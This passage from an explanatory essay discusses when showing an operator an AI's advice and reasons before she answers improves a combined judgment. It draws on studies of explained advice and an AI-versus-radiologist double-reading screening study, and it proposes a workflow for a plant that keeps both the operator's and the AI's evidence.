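Seeing the AI's advice first helps most when a person can check the AI's reasons against evidence the AI lacks. Suppose the AI's 4 to 1 rests entirely on one vibration sensor, and the operator knows that the sensor came loose yesterday. If she answers first, she reports 2 to 1 from the bearings, and the software combines the two into 8 to 1. If the screen shows her that the AI relied on that sensor, she can discard the AI's evidence and stay at 2 to 1, which is correct. Seeing only "80%" wouldn't help her, because she couldn't tell that it depended on the loose sensor.

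Tests of explained advice have mostly not covered this situation. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with advice that came with explanations or similar aids, in 16 experimental conditions with 50,390 judgments. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three conditions where it was worse all used the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers. But the explanations in these studies mostly highlighted words in a review or regions of an image that the person could already see, and participants had nothing like a loose sensor to report.

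People can be good at catching an AI's errors when their job is to check it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed a first reader's opinions on the mammograms of 220 women. The first reader was either an AI or another radiologist. The reviewers' odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This did not fully make up for the AI's extra false alarms, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first.

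A plant can keep both kinds of information by recording the operator's credence, then showing her the AI's estimate and its reasons, and asking whether she knows of anything wrong with them. If she reports a loose sensor, the software should use only her revised credence, because multiplying it by the AI's odds would bring the faulty evidence back. If she has no specific objection, the software combines her first answer with the AI's estimate, allowing for any known overlap. This way, an experienced operator who thinks the pump sounds wrong but can't explain why still influences the result.
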